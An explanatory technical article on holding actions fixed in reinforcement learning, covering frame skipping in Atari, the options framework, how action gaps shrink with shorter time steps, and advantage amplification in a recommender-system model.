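# Holding actions fixed in reinforcement learning: clearer choices against slower reactions

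## What does it mean to hold an action, and what is an option?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. At each time step, the agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. Textbook agents usually choose an action at every step, but an agent can choose once and keep the same action for several steps. Researchers call this action repetition, action persistence or, in video games, frame skipping.

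Games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, became a standard test for reinforcement learning agents. The console draws 60 frames a second, so an agent that chooses on every frame makes 60 choices a second. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) describes a frame skip of 4, which means the agent chooses once every 1/15 of a second and holds the joystick in position between choices. Holding the action makes good and bad choices easier to tell apart, because a bad action does its harm several times before the agent can replace it. It also slows the agent's reactions. If a ball bounces just after a choice, the agent can't respond until the hold ends.

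*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the usual software for these experiments, lists 18 possible joystick inputs. If an agent can choose a new input on every frame, looking one second ahead takes about 18⁶⁰, or 10⁷⁵, simulation steps. If it holds each input for four frames, it has only 18¹⁵ sequences to consider, roughly 7 × 10¹⁸. That is still far too many to search, but holding inputs has already ruled out nearly all of the original sequences, and some of those may have been the good ones.

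### States, values and gaps

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, call the most commonly accepted formalism in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, an expected reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, and the earlier history adds nothing. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards:

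G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead the return reaches. Here it is 100 steps, or 1.7 seconds of game time for a player who chooses an action on every frame.

Two value functions follow from the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards:

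Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's average choice in the same state. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Suppose moving left is worth 10 and staying put is worth 9.5, and the policy moves left 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. Then V is 9.9, the advantage of moving left is 0.1, the advantage of staying put is −0.4, and the action gap is 0.5. If the agent always took the best action, V would be 10 and the advantage of the second-best action would be −0.5, the negative of the gap. An agent that learns from noisy estimates needs both advantages and action gaps to be large compared with the noise.

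All of this assumes that the agent sees the full state, but often it sees only part of it. The blogger danieltakeshi (2016), in *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*, gives the example of Breakout, where the right move depends on whether the ball is going up or down, which a single frame does not show. Different states then look alike, and the agent has to base its choice on the history of its observations or a summary of it. A common summary is frame stacking, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes as joining the latest frame to previous ones. Skipping frames can hide objects from the agent. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* points out that shots in Space Invaders appear only on every second frame, so an agent that looks only at the other frames never sees them. But danieltakeshi argues that frames spaced further apart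 show motion more clearly.

### Options

People rarely think in units as small as a joystick frame. They decide to open a door, and the muscle movements follow. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave reinforcement learning a formal version of this, the option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the option runs;
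- a termination condition β, where β(s) is the probability that the option ends on reaching state s.

For an option named open-the-door, the initiation set I contains the states with a door present, the policy π has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination probability β is 1 once the door is open. When the option ends, the agent picks another. A single action also fits the definition, as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options.

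Options take varying amounts of time, but every action in a Markov decision process lasts exactly one step. A semi-Markov decision process drops that requirement. For each state and choice, it specifies the expected discounted reward collected along the way and a joint probability for where the choice ends and how long it takes. Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process, together with any fixed set of options that the agent runs to their end, is a semi-Markov decision process. This holds because the underlying world is Markov and an option's behavior can depend only on what has happened since it started. The expected reward and the joint probability therefore depend only on the option and the state where it began.

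In the middle of an option, the current state alone is no longer enough to predict what happens next. A robot's hand halfway between table and shelf may be picking something up or putting it down, and its next movement depends on which option is running. The process is called "semi-Markov" because it is Markov when the agent chooses an option but not necessarily between choices.

If option o starts in state s and lasts k steps, its value is

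Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ) ]

where sₖ is the state in which it ends. The γᵏ stays inside the expectation because k is random. Ordinary learning methods carry over with this one change. The agent adds up the discounted rewards while the option runs, and at the end it discounts the value of the new state by γᵏ instead of γ.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the gain and the risk of planning with options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. When they computed values by repeated sweeps over the grid using single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep. With options that walk to a hallway, the values spread a room at a time, and two sweeps covered the whole grid when the goal was a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task, because every option ended in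 a hallway, but adding the single moves back fixed this. In general, an agent restricted to a set of options is guaranteed only the best result those options allow.

### The process an agent faces when it holds every action

Action repetition is about the simplest option. It can start in any state, always takes the same action a, and ends after k steps, as *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) describes. Strictly, the option has to count steps, because the state does not show how many have passed. Klissarov and colleagues mention that an option with a time limit can avoid counting by ending with a constant probability of 1/k at each step, which gives the same average duration. *Go-Explore* (2019), a method for games where rewards are hard to find, used a similar random hold, repeating the last action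 with 95% probability while it explored.

With a fixed k, every option lasts equally long, so the agent again faces an ordinary Markov decision process with a longer time step. The states and actions stay the same, but the other components change as follows.

- Reward: rₖ(s, a) = E[ r(s₀, a) + γr(s₁, a) + … + γᵏ⁻¹r(sₖ₋₁, a) ], where s₀ = s and the agent takes a at every step.
- Transitions: Pₖ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of being in s′ after k steps of a.
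- Discount: γᵏ.

The best value the agent can reach under this regime then satisfies

Qₖ(s, a) = rₖ(s, a) + γᵏ Σ Pₖ(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′), summed over s′

Metelli and colleagues point out that holding an action for k steps can be described in two equivalent ways. The agent follows either an unusual policy in the original process, which has to remember its last action and count steps, or an ordinary policy in a changed environment, the k-step process. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore run on the k-step process without modification.

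Suppose the discount per frame γ is 0.99, each action is held for k = 4 frames, and every frame gives a reward of 1. One decision then collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 3.94, and the discount per decision is about 0.961. The total discounted reward is 100, the same as for an agent that chooses on every frame, so values in the two processes are on the same scale. The effective horizon falls from 100 decisions to about 25, which still cover about 100 frames. An experimenter who lengthens the hold but leaves the discount at 0.99 per decision also changes the task, because the effective horizon becomes 400 frames.

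### Three ways to commit

A held action is open-loop, meaning that the agent acts for k steps without using new observations. An option is usually closed-loop, so the agent keeps using new observations while its aim stays fixed. For example, a robot opening a door watches the handle throughout and adjusts its grip when its hand slips. Unless the designer also allows interruption, the robot carries on with the door even when something more urgent comes up. An action chunk is a list of possibly different actions that the agent chooses at once and carries out wholly or partly without using new observations.

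With 18 inputs and four frames, there are 18 possible holds and 18⁴ = 104,976 possible chunks. The number of chunks grows exponentially with the number of frames, k, while the number of holds stays the same. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason why repetition can run to much larger k in practice. But an agent that plays a chunk to its end is as unable to react to new events as one that holds an input for the same number of frames. Even if the chunk includes a turn planned for the third frame, the agent cannot respond to something that happens on that frame.

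An option can react to small changes, but only those its policy covers. Klissarov and colleagues describe a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, where a ready-made door-opening skill might fail but a more flexible low-level policy could have coped. They also note that committing spreads the computation spent on a decision over many steps, which matters when a single choice requires a large neural network or a long search.

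Action repetition came before the options framework. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues trace it to *Transition Point Dynamic Programming* (1994), in which Buckland and Lawrence worked on systems with inertia, such as a car on a race track. Neighbouring states in such systems tend to share the same best action, so their method stored actions only at "transition points" and kept the current action going everywhere else. Its update rule already used the discounted sum over the held steps and the discount raised to the number of steps. On the race track, the method learned the best policy much sooner than standard Q-learning and stored at most 15% as many values. Each hold lasted until the system reached a transition point, rather than for a set time, so the controller had to keep checking its state while it repeated the action. Sutton and colleagues later supplied the general framework, in which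 a constant action, a reactive skill and a fixed list of actions are all options.

### A warning about "frame skip"

Sources count skipped frames in two incompatible ways. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, count only the extra repeats, so "skip 0" means a fresh choice on every frame, or k = 1. Bellemare and colleagues describe their agents as acting every 5 frames, and Braylan and colleagues list those agents under skip 4. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) calls the same rate, 12 choices a second, a frame skip of 5. The simulator's current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Environments*, counts the total number of times the action runs, so its "NoFrameskip" version has a frame skip of 1.

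| Where | Setting as written | k |
|---|---|---|
| Braylan and colleagues | skip 0 | 1 |
| Braylan and colleagues, on DeepMind's DQN agent | skip 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Braylan and colleagues, on the agents of Bellemare and colleagues | skip 4 | 5 |
| *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* | frame_skip=5 | 5 |
| Farama Foundation, "NoFrameskip" | frameskip=1 | 1 |
| Farama Foundation, current default | frameskip=4 | 4 |

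The discrepancy is trivial at a skip of 180, but at the lowest skips it determines whether an action is held at all.

Training budgets have a similar problem. *Go-Explore* separates "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", on which the agent acts, and there are usually four times as many game frames as training frames. Even when k = 1, an action can repeat without the agent choosing it. In the current default environments, the simulator replaces the agent's action with the previous one 25% of the time to keep agents from memorising a game.

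## Why do good and bad actions look alike when decisions are frequent?

An agent that chooses an action on every frame of an Atari game holds each one for only 1/60 of a second before its policy chooses again. The values Q(s, a) of two actions can therefore differ only through the reward they earn in that time and the slightly different states they lead to.

Suppose a bad action lowers the return by one point for every second the agent uses it. At 60 decisions a second, using it once lowers the return by 1/60 of a point, so the action gap is 0.017. At 15 decisions a second, the gap is 0.067. If the agent's estimate of one of the two actions' values is off by 0.05, the error is three times the gap at 60 decisions a second but smaller than the gap at 15.

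A minute of the bad action loses 60 points at either rate. Q-learning, the standard method, estimates Q from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate. But it compares single decisions, and each one accounts for a smaller share of that loss when decisions are more frequent.

In *Advantage Updating*, a US Air Force technical report, Baird (1993) argued that one wrong action in a long run of good ones usually changes the total reward very little, while states far apart can differ greatly in value. As the time step shrinks, the values of the actions in a state get closer, so smaller errors can change which action looks best. In continuous time, Baird wrote, "the Q function contains no information about the policy". Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, credit the informal argument to Baird's 1994 conference paper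 and turn it into a theorem.

### The proof

Tallec and colleagues start with an environment that changes continuously and without randomness. The state follows ds/dt = F(s, a), where F is the velocity of the state under action a. The agent receives reward at a rate of r(s, a) per second. It chooses an action every δt seconds and keeps it until the next choice.

The reward for one step is then r(s, a)δt, and the discount for one step is γ^δt, where γ is now the discount per second. With this discount, the agent looks equally far ahead in seconds at every decision rate, but the values of different actions in the same state still converge as δt shrinks.

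Their Theorem 2 states that

Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

for every state and action, where O(δt) stands for a term no larger than some constant times δt when δt is small. The proof expands each part of Q for a short step:

1. By definition, Q(s, a) = r(s, a)δt + γ^δt V(s′), where s′ is the next state.
2. In a short time the state moves by its velocity times the time, so s′ = s + F(s, a)δt, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than δt.
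3. If V is smooth, its value at s′ is V(s) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a)δt, again plus a smaller remainder. Here ∇V is the slope of V in each direction of the state space.
4. The discount is close to 1: γ^δt = 1 + δt ln γ, plus a remainder of order δt².

Putting these into the first line gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ ] + smaller terms

Apart from the smaller terms, the action appears only inside the brackets, which are multiplied by δt. When δt reaches zero, Q equals V for every action. The expression in the brackets is the advantage per second, which does not vanish as δt shrinks. Tallec and colleagues derive the exact expression in their appendix, although the theorem requires only the order of the difference between Q and V.

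Subtracting the expressions for two actions a and b removes everything they share:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≈ δt [ r(s, a) − r(s, b) + ∇V(s)·(F(s, a) − F(s, b)) ]

An action can be worse because it earns less now or because it leads to a less valuable state. Both losses build up over time, at a combined rate of one point per second in the opening example.

The proof assumes that V has bounded slopes, which is not true in some tasks. Tallec and colleagues give the example of swinging up a pendulum. From some positions the agent can push the pendulum straight to the top, and from others it has to swing it back and forth first. The optimal value jumps at the boundary, so a single action there can matter a great deal, however short it is. The same is roughly true of the last frame on which a paddle can still reach a ball. The collapse holds almost everywhere in such tasks, but not at these points.

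The gap in value between good and bad actions also shrinks in systems with continuous random noise. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm…* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same O(δt) result for these systems, provided that rewards are bounded and values are smooth.

### How the collapse slows learning

Baird worked out the exact Q function for a small control problem. The state x is a position on a line, the action u is a velocity, and the reward rate is −x² − u², so the agent should bring x to zero without moving too fast. With very short steps and no discounting, Baird's formula reduces to

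Q(x, u) ≈ −x² − δt(x + u)²

The best action is u = −x. At x = 1, standing still instead of moving at the best speed lowers the value by δt, the length of a time step. With steps of 0.0001 seconds, the values of the two actions are both near −1 and differ by 0.0001. In Baird's plot of Q at this step size, the bump that marks the best action is too small to see.

Baird then counted the steps Q-learning needed to find the best policy to three decimal places, tuning its learning rate separately for each step size. It took 1,003 steps at δt = 0.01, 96,764 at 0.0001 and about 10.5 million at 0.000001, or roughly 10/δt. Baird's alternative, advantage updating, stores the advantage divided by δt and took 216 steps at all three sizes. Each step began in a freshly drawn state, so the counts are numbers of samples. Q-learning therefore needed far more data and computation at smaller step sizes, although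 each run came to about ten seconds of simulated time.

Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994), in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, found a similar pattern in a game where a missile chases a plane. They gave each method 40,000 updates at each of four step sizes, from 0.05 down to 0.00005. Q-learning's policy error grew as the steps got shorter. At small step sizes, ordinary Q-learning did better with a learning rate of zero, meaning no learning at all, than with a rate of 10⁻⁸. Some of this could be because 40,000 updates cover a thousand times less simulated time at the shortest step than at the longest. But a version of advantage updating, given the same number of updates, ended with a lower error at every step size.

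### When does a small gap do harm?

Whether the agent ranks two actions correctly depends on the difference between the errors in their estimated values. If both estimates are 0.05 too high, the ranking is still right, but if one is 0.05 too high and the other 0.05 too low, the comparison is off by 0.10, enough to reverse even the gap of 0.067 at 15 decisions a second. The ranking is certain to be right only when each error is less than half the gap. With errors of up to 0.05 and a loss of one point per second, the agent would have to keep each action for more than a tenth of a second.

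Errors are usually smaller than the worst case. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the agent picks the worse action 41% of the time at 60 decisions a second and 17% of the time at 15. Random guessing would pick it 50% of the time.

A single mistake does little harm when the gap is small. A conference slide by Farahmand (2011) for *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* makes this point: "Not a big deal if we choose the wrong one!" But these small losses add up, because an agent making 60 decisions a second makes 3,600 a minute. In the example above, its mistakes lose about 24 points a minute, compared with about 10 at 15 decisions a second.

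Consistent errors can do more damage. Consecutive frames look alike, so a neural network is likely to make similar errors on them, and the agent can choose the same wrong action many times in a row. If it always chooses that action, it loses 0.017 points per frame, which adds up to the full 60 points a minute.

*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) builds its analysis on an exact identity for how these losses add up. For a task of fixed duration, a policy's shortfall against the optimal one is the expected sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, where the star marks optimal values. A task lasting T seconds has T/δt steps. If the agent loses an amount of order δt on each step, its total loss is of order T, so shortening the time step does not reduce it.

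### Farahmand's theorem

Practitioners often noticed that an agent can behave almost perfectly while its value estimates are still far off. Farahmand explained this in the same 2011 paper with a theorem about greedy policies, which always take the action with the highest estimated value. The theorem covers problems with two actions, and the action gap in state s is g(s) = |Q*(s, 1) − Q*(s, 2)|.

Its main condition is that small gaps are rare. For states drawn from those the optimal policy visits in the long run, there must be constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0 such that

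P(0 < g(s) ≤ t) ≤ c tᶻ, with z = ζ, for every t > 0

A larger ζ means fewer states with gaps close to zero. With ζ = 0 and c = 1, the condition always holds, because no probability exceeds 1. The condition excludes states where the gap is exactly zero, since either choice is optimal there.

Let ε be the largest error in any estimated action value. The greedy policy can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε, and each wrong choice then costs at most 2ε. The share of states with such gaps is at most c(2ε)^ζ. Multiplying the cost by the share gives the average loss per step, and adding up the future steps gives

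loss ≤ C · c · (2ε)^(1+ζ)

The factor C sums over the discounted future and accounts for the greedy policy visiting different states from the optimal one. The theorem's other condition is that C must be finite.

Older bounds on the loss were proportional to the error ε, whereas with ζ = 1, halving ε cuts Farahmand's bound to a quarter. In a test problem with 500 states in a row, the loss shrank roughly as the 1.85th power of the error, so a tenfold drop in error came with about a seventyfold drop in loss. If every nonzero gap is larger than 2ε, the greedy policy makes no mistakes. For instance, if the gaps are at least one point, an agent whose values are all off by 0.4 still acts optimally. Farahmand left problems with more than two actions to later work. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) also gives a tighter bound when the gaps have a margin.

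Farahmand did not vary the time step, but the result of Tallec and colleagues can be substituted into the bound. If all gaps shrink in proportion to δt, the constant c grows as 1/δt^ζ, because more states now fall below any given threshold. C grows at least as fast as 1/δt, because the same stretch of time contains more steps. If C grows no faster than that, the bound is proportional to

(ε/δt)^(1+ζ)

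So the error has to be judged relative to the time step. Going from 15 to 60 decisions a second with the same value error multiplies the bound by 4 when ζ = 0 and by 16 when ζ = 1. The actual loss can't keep growing like that, since in the opening example it never exceeds one point per second. But the theorem guarantees little once the errors are large compared with δt.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that, under fairly strong conditions, errors in comparing actions can shrink along with the gaps between the actions' values. Their method learns a model of how the system moves and computes action values from it. An error in the model's estimate of the velocity affects the next state only in proportion to the time step δt, so the error in comparing actions shrinks with the time step too. After n episodes this error is of order δt/√n, which leads to a loss of order δt/n per step and T/n per episode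 of length T. The total loss therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, and more frequent decisions don't make it grow faster. An earlier guarantee that they cite has a term proportional to the fourth power of the number of steps, which grows 16-fold when the time step is halved.

The proof requires smooth values and a velocity that is linear in the unknown parameters, and its constants can grow exponentially with T. A neural network that estimates Q directly has no comparable guarantee. It mostly has to fit differences in Q between states, which stay the same size as δt shrinks.

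Shrinking the time step also pushes the discount factor per step toward 1, but standard convergence proofs for Q-learning require it to be below 1. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) shows that, for systems driven by continuous noise, the regularity of the motion can still keep the error bounds under control.

### The noise shrinks more slowly than the gap

Q is the average return, but some agents learn the return's whole probability distribution instead. Two actions with nearly equal averages might still have quite different distributions, which could help such an agent tell them apart. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the distributions also become alike as δt shrinks, but more slowly. The gap between averages shrinks in proportion to δt. The distance between distributions shrinks no faster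 than √δt in some noisy problems, and at least that fast in a broad class of problems with smooth rewards and a finite duration. They measure this distance by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Without randomness, the two gaps are identical.

One of their examples shows where the square root comes from. An agent starts at zero on a line and, for ten seconds, collects reward at a rate equal to its position. One action keeps it in place, and the other pushes it right at 10 units a second, with random noise added to its motion. If the agent pushes for one step of length δt and then stays put, its return is about ten times the position it reached. The push adds 100δt to the average return, and the noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 10√δt.

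| Decisions per second | Average gain from one push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| 6,000 | 0.017 | 0.13 |

Deciding a hundred times as often makes the gain a hundred times smaller but the noise only ten times smaller. The agent therefore needs about a hundred times as many samples to estimate the gain with the same relative error.

Dividing everything by δt, as Baird did, restores the average gain to 100 at both rates, but the standard deviation is then 77 at the lower rate and 775 at the higher one. Dividing by √δt keeps the standard deviation steady, but the average gain shrinks as decisions become more frequent. Wiltzer and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated option trading, using models fitted to data from ten stocks. Dividing by √δt gave the best results at all but the two lowest decision rates. At 35 decisions a second, a standard distributional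 agent had trouble distinguishing its two actions in the starting state, even though one immediately ended the episode with the lowest possible return.

Yao and colleagues encountered the same noise in a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. The method estimates velocity by dividing each change in the state by δt. Shorter steps bring these estimates closer to the true continuous motion on average, but also make each one noisier, because the random part of the change shrinks only as √δt. They conclude that with a fixed number of samples, a finer time step does not necessarily produce a better policy.

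## How does holding an action widen the gap?

In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "advantage amplification" for the way holding an action widens the gap. They worked at Google and encountered the problem of small gaps in recommender systems, which choose the next video, song or news story to show a user.

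A recommender system is rewarded for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Engagement depends partly on the user's overall satisfaction with the system, which changes slowly and which the system can't observe. Mladenov and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Hohnhold and colleagues that ad quality changes people's readiness to click over a period of months. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a policy's effects on such hidden states can stretch over 10,000 to 100,000 recommendations. A single recommendation therefore has very little long-term effect, and the difference in immediate engagement between two items is often much larger.

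The system also has to guess the user's satisfaction from past behavior. It keeps some summary of the history, called a belief state, and any summary it can afford to compute leaves things out. Let ε be the largest error this causes in the predicted probabilities of the next state. Mladenov and colleagues bound the resulting error in the action values by

δ = ε r_max / (1−γ)²

where r_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and probabilities that are off by a tenth of a percentage point, δ is 10, although no state can be worth more than 100. This is a worst case, but more data won't reduce it, because the missing information isn't in the summary at all.

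As in Farahmand's theorem, mistakes are possible only where the action gap is at most 2δ. They do the most harm when every gap is just below 2δ, and little harm when some gaps are large and the rest are tiny. Mladenov and colleagues wanted to move from the first case to the second by holding actions.

### The Choc-Kale model

They illustrated the problem with a deliberately simple model of a user. The system can recommend Choc, which is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction over time, or Kale, which is less appealing but raises it. The user's experience so far is a number p. Each recommendation changes it to

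p′ = βp + 1 after Kale, and p′ = βp − 1 after Choc

and satisfaction is s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Engagement is random, with an average of 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their experiments use β = 0.9, which keeps p between −10 and 10, and τ = 0.25.

For a user with p = 0, satisfaction is 0.50. One Kale raises it to 0.56 and one Choc lowers it to 0.44, but Choc immediately earns an average of 4 and Kale only 1. Recommending only Choc eventually lowers satisfaction to 0.08 and earns about 0.6 per recommendation. Recommending only Kale raises satisfaction to 0.92 and earns about 1.8. Repeating two Kales and one Choc earns more than either, about 2.9.

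In this model, the system loses little by holding its recommendations. If it makes each recommendation five times in a row, so that the pattern becomes ten Kales and five Chocs, it still earns about 2.8.

Mladenov and colleagues computed the action values and found that Kale was better for dissatisfied users and Choc for satisfied ones, but the values of the two actions were close. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the satisfaction the agent observes and ran Q-learning ten times. The learned values of Choc and Kale became practically indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels.

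### Adding up the gaps

The gap between two held actions follows from the one-step gaps. Suppose the agent holds a worse action b for k steps and then acts optimally. It passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ and collects rewards r₀, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁. At each state, the loss from taking b once is

gᵢ = V\*(sᵢ) − Q\*(sᵢ, b) = V\*(sᵢ) − rᵢ − γV\*(sᵢ₊₁)

If the environment is random, these are expected values. Multiplying gᵢ by γⁱ and adding up all k steps cancels every value in the middle, because one term subtracts it and the next adds it back. What remains is

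g₀ + γg₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹gₖ₋₁ = V\*(s₀) − [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV\*(sₖ) ]

The square brackets contain the value of holding b. If the best action a stays best for k steps, an optimal agent would take it at each of those steps anyway, so holding it is worth V\*(s₀). The left-hand side is therefore the gap between holding a and holding b, which equals the discounted sum of the one-step gaps along the path the agent follows while holding b.

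If the one-step gap is g at every step, the sum is g(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ), or 4.9g with γ = 0.99 and k = 5. In the Choc-Kale model, the one-step gap is exactly constant at p = −10, because the user is already as dissatisfied as possible and further Chocs don't change p. The gap there is about 2 points for one recommendation and about 10 for five.

In other states, the held gap depends on where each action leads during the hold. It grows less if the worse action leads to states where that action is less bad. If the better action stops being the best during its own hold, the resulting losses reduce the held gap, which can end up smaller than the one-step gap or even reversed.

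Holding an action helps because it widens the gap between the values without raising their overall level, and errors often grow with that level. Suppose the best action is worth 100, the second-best is worth 99.98, and each estimate can be off by 0.03. The errors can easily reverse the ranking. Holding for five steps leaves the best action at 100 and lowers the other to about 99.90. If the errors are still at most 0.03, the agent always ranks the two correctly. Multiplying every reward by five would also make the gap five times as large, but the values would become 500 and 499.9, and the errors would grow to 0.15 and be just as likely to reverse the ranking.

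### What the theorem guarantees

Gaps are rarely constant, so Mladenov and colleagues limit how fast they can change. The smoothness constant L is the most that an action's optimal value can change from one step to the next. Their Theorem 2 covers every state where the one-step gap A is at least 2kL. If the agent holds all its actions for k steps, the gap Aₖ between held actions satisfies

Aₖ ≥ A(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) − 2L(γ + 2γ² + … + kγᵏ) − 2kL/(1−γ)

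The first term is the growth of a constant gap. The second allows for drift, because at each step the better action can lose L and the worse one can gain L, so the gap can close by 2L. The last term bounds what the agent loses by having to keep holding actions in the future.

For γ = 0.99 and k = 5, this becomes

Aₖ ≥ 4.9A − 29L − 1,000L

The right-hand side is larger than A only if A is more than about 264L. If A is below about 210L, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees even that the better action has the higher value. The sum printed for the drift term is also slightly wrong, because it counts five changes and a five-step hold has only four between its steps. Correcting it lowers the threshold from 264L to 261L.

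Nearly all of the threshold comes from the 1,000L term, which is very pessimistic. It assumes that the better action leads to the largest possible future loss from holding and the worse action leads to none. But the agent has to hold its later actions whichever action it picks now, so most of that loss cancels if both actions lead to similar states. For a one-step gap of 100L, the theorem guarantees only that the held gap is above −539L. If the agent held just this one action and then chose freely, the corrected drift argument would guarantee a gap of at least 471L.

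When the system can see satisfaction perfectly and γ is 0.99, the theorem guarantees nothing in the Choc-Kale model, which motivated it. For a user close to full satisfaction, one Choc lowers the value of the next Choc by about 4.4, so L is at least 4.4. The theorem then applies only to gaps of 44 or more, and it guarantees a wider gap only above about 1,160. But the model's one-step gaps are about 2 at most, and even the most satisfied user is worth only about 300 in total. The sum of one-step gaps still explains why holding can help in this model, as it does for the user at p = −10.

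Mladenov and colleagues also note that the guarantee covers every state as L goes to zero. But shortening the time step doesn't bring the guarantee closer to covering every state, because the gap and L both shrink roughly in proportion to the time step. Their ratio stays about the same, while 1/(1−γ) grows.

### Is the smoothness condition strong enough?

As printed, the condition limits only how much the value of the action just taken can change. If action b leads from one state to another, the value of b can differ by at most L between them. The proof also needs a limit on how quickly the value of the better action can fall while the agent holds the worse one.

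A small example shows that this matters. Let γ = 0.99, and consider three states:

- In X, action a earns 1 and stays in X. Action b earns 0.9 and leads to Y.
- In Y, action b earns 0.9 and stays in Y. Action a earns nothing and leads to Z.
- In Z, both actions earn nothing and stay in Z.

In X, action a is worth 100 and b is worth 90, so the gap is 10. In Y, b is still worth 90, and no other move changes the value of the action taken. By the printed definition, L is zero, and Theorem 2 implies that holding an action for five steps widens the gap in X to at least 49.

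The gap stays at 10 because all the damage happens in the first step, when the agent leaves X for good. In Y, b is the best action, so repeating it does no further harm. Holding an action amplifies only harm that builds up over time.

To repair the theorem, L has to limit the change in every action's value, whichever action the agent takes. In the example, the value of a falls from 100 in X to 0 in Y, so L is at least 100 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Mladenov and colleagues already reason this way in their text, where the best action's value falls by at most L and the second-best action's value rises by at most L.

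### What does a fixed budget of steps buy?

A wider gap helps only if the errors don't grow as much. Holding also leaves the agent with fewer decisions to learn from. Whitney, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Embeddings* that an agent that treats each block of k steps as one action gets only N/k observations from N steps. Whether holding helps overall depends on where the errors come from.

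Suppose the agent has 10,000 steps for each of two actions. The one-step gap is 0.02. Holding each action for five steps widens the gap to about 0.10 but leaves the agent with 2,000 samples of each action instead of 10,000.

If the error comes from missing information about the state, more samples wouldn't have reduced it anyway. If the error stays the same size, the gap grows by a factor of k relative to it.

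If the noise comes mainly from what happens after the hold, each sample is about as noisy as before. With 1/k as many samples, the error of the average is √k times as large. But the gap is k times as large, so the ratio of gap to error improves by a factor of √k.

If the noise comes only from the hold, each of the k steps adds its own noise, so a sample is √k times as noisy. There are also k times fewer samples, so the error of the average grows by a factor of √k × √k = k, which cancels the whole gain from the wider gap.

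The table gives values for independent samples, ignoring the small effect of discounting. The fixed error is 0.05. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 per sample when it comes after the hold, and 1 per step when it comes during the hold.

| Source of error | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = 5 | Gap ÷ error at k = 1 | Gap ÷ error at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information about the state | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2 |
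| Noise after the hold | 0.010 | 0.022 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Noise during the hold | 0.010 | 0.050 | 2 | 2 |

The learning method partly determines which row applies. When an agent judges an action by the full return that follows it, that return includes noise from hundreds of later steps, so most of the noise comes after the hold. Q-learning replaces those later rewards with its estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is already good, nearly all the remaining noise arises during the hold, and holding the action gains almost nothing.

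Metelli and colleagues describe the choice of control frequency as a trade-off in which frequent decisions allow better policies and infrequent ones need fewer samples. The table suggests that if samples are counted in environment steps, infrequent decisions don't always need fewer of them, though they do when the noise comes mainly after the hold.

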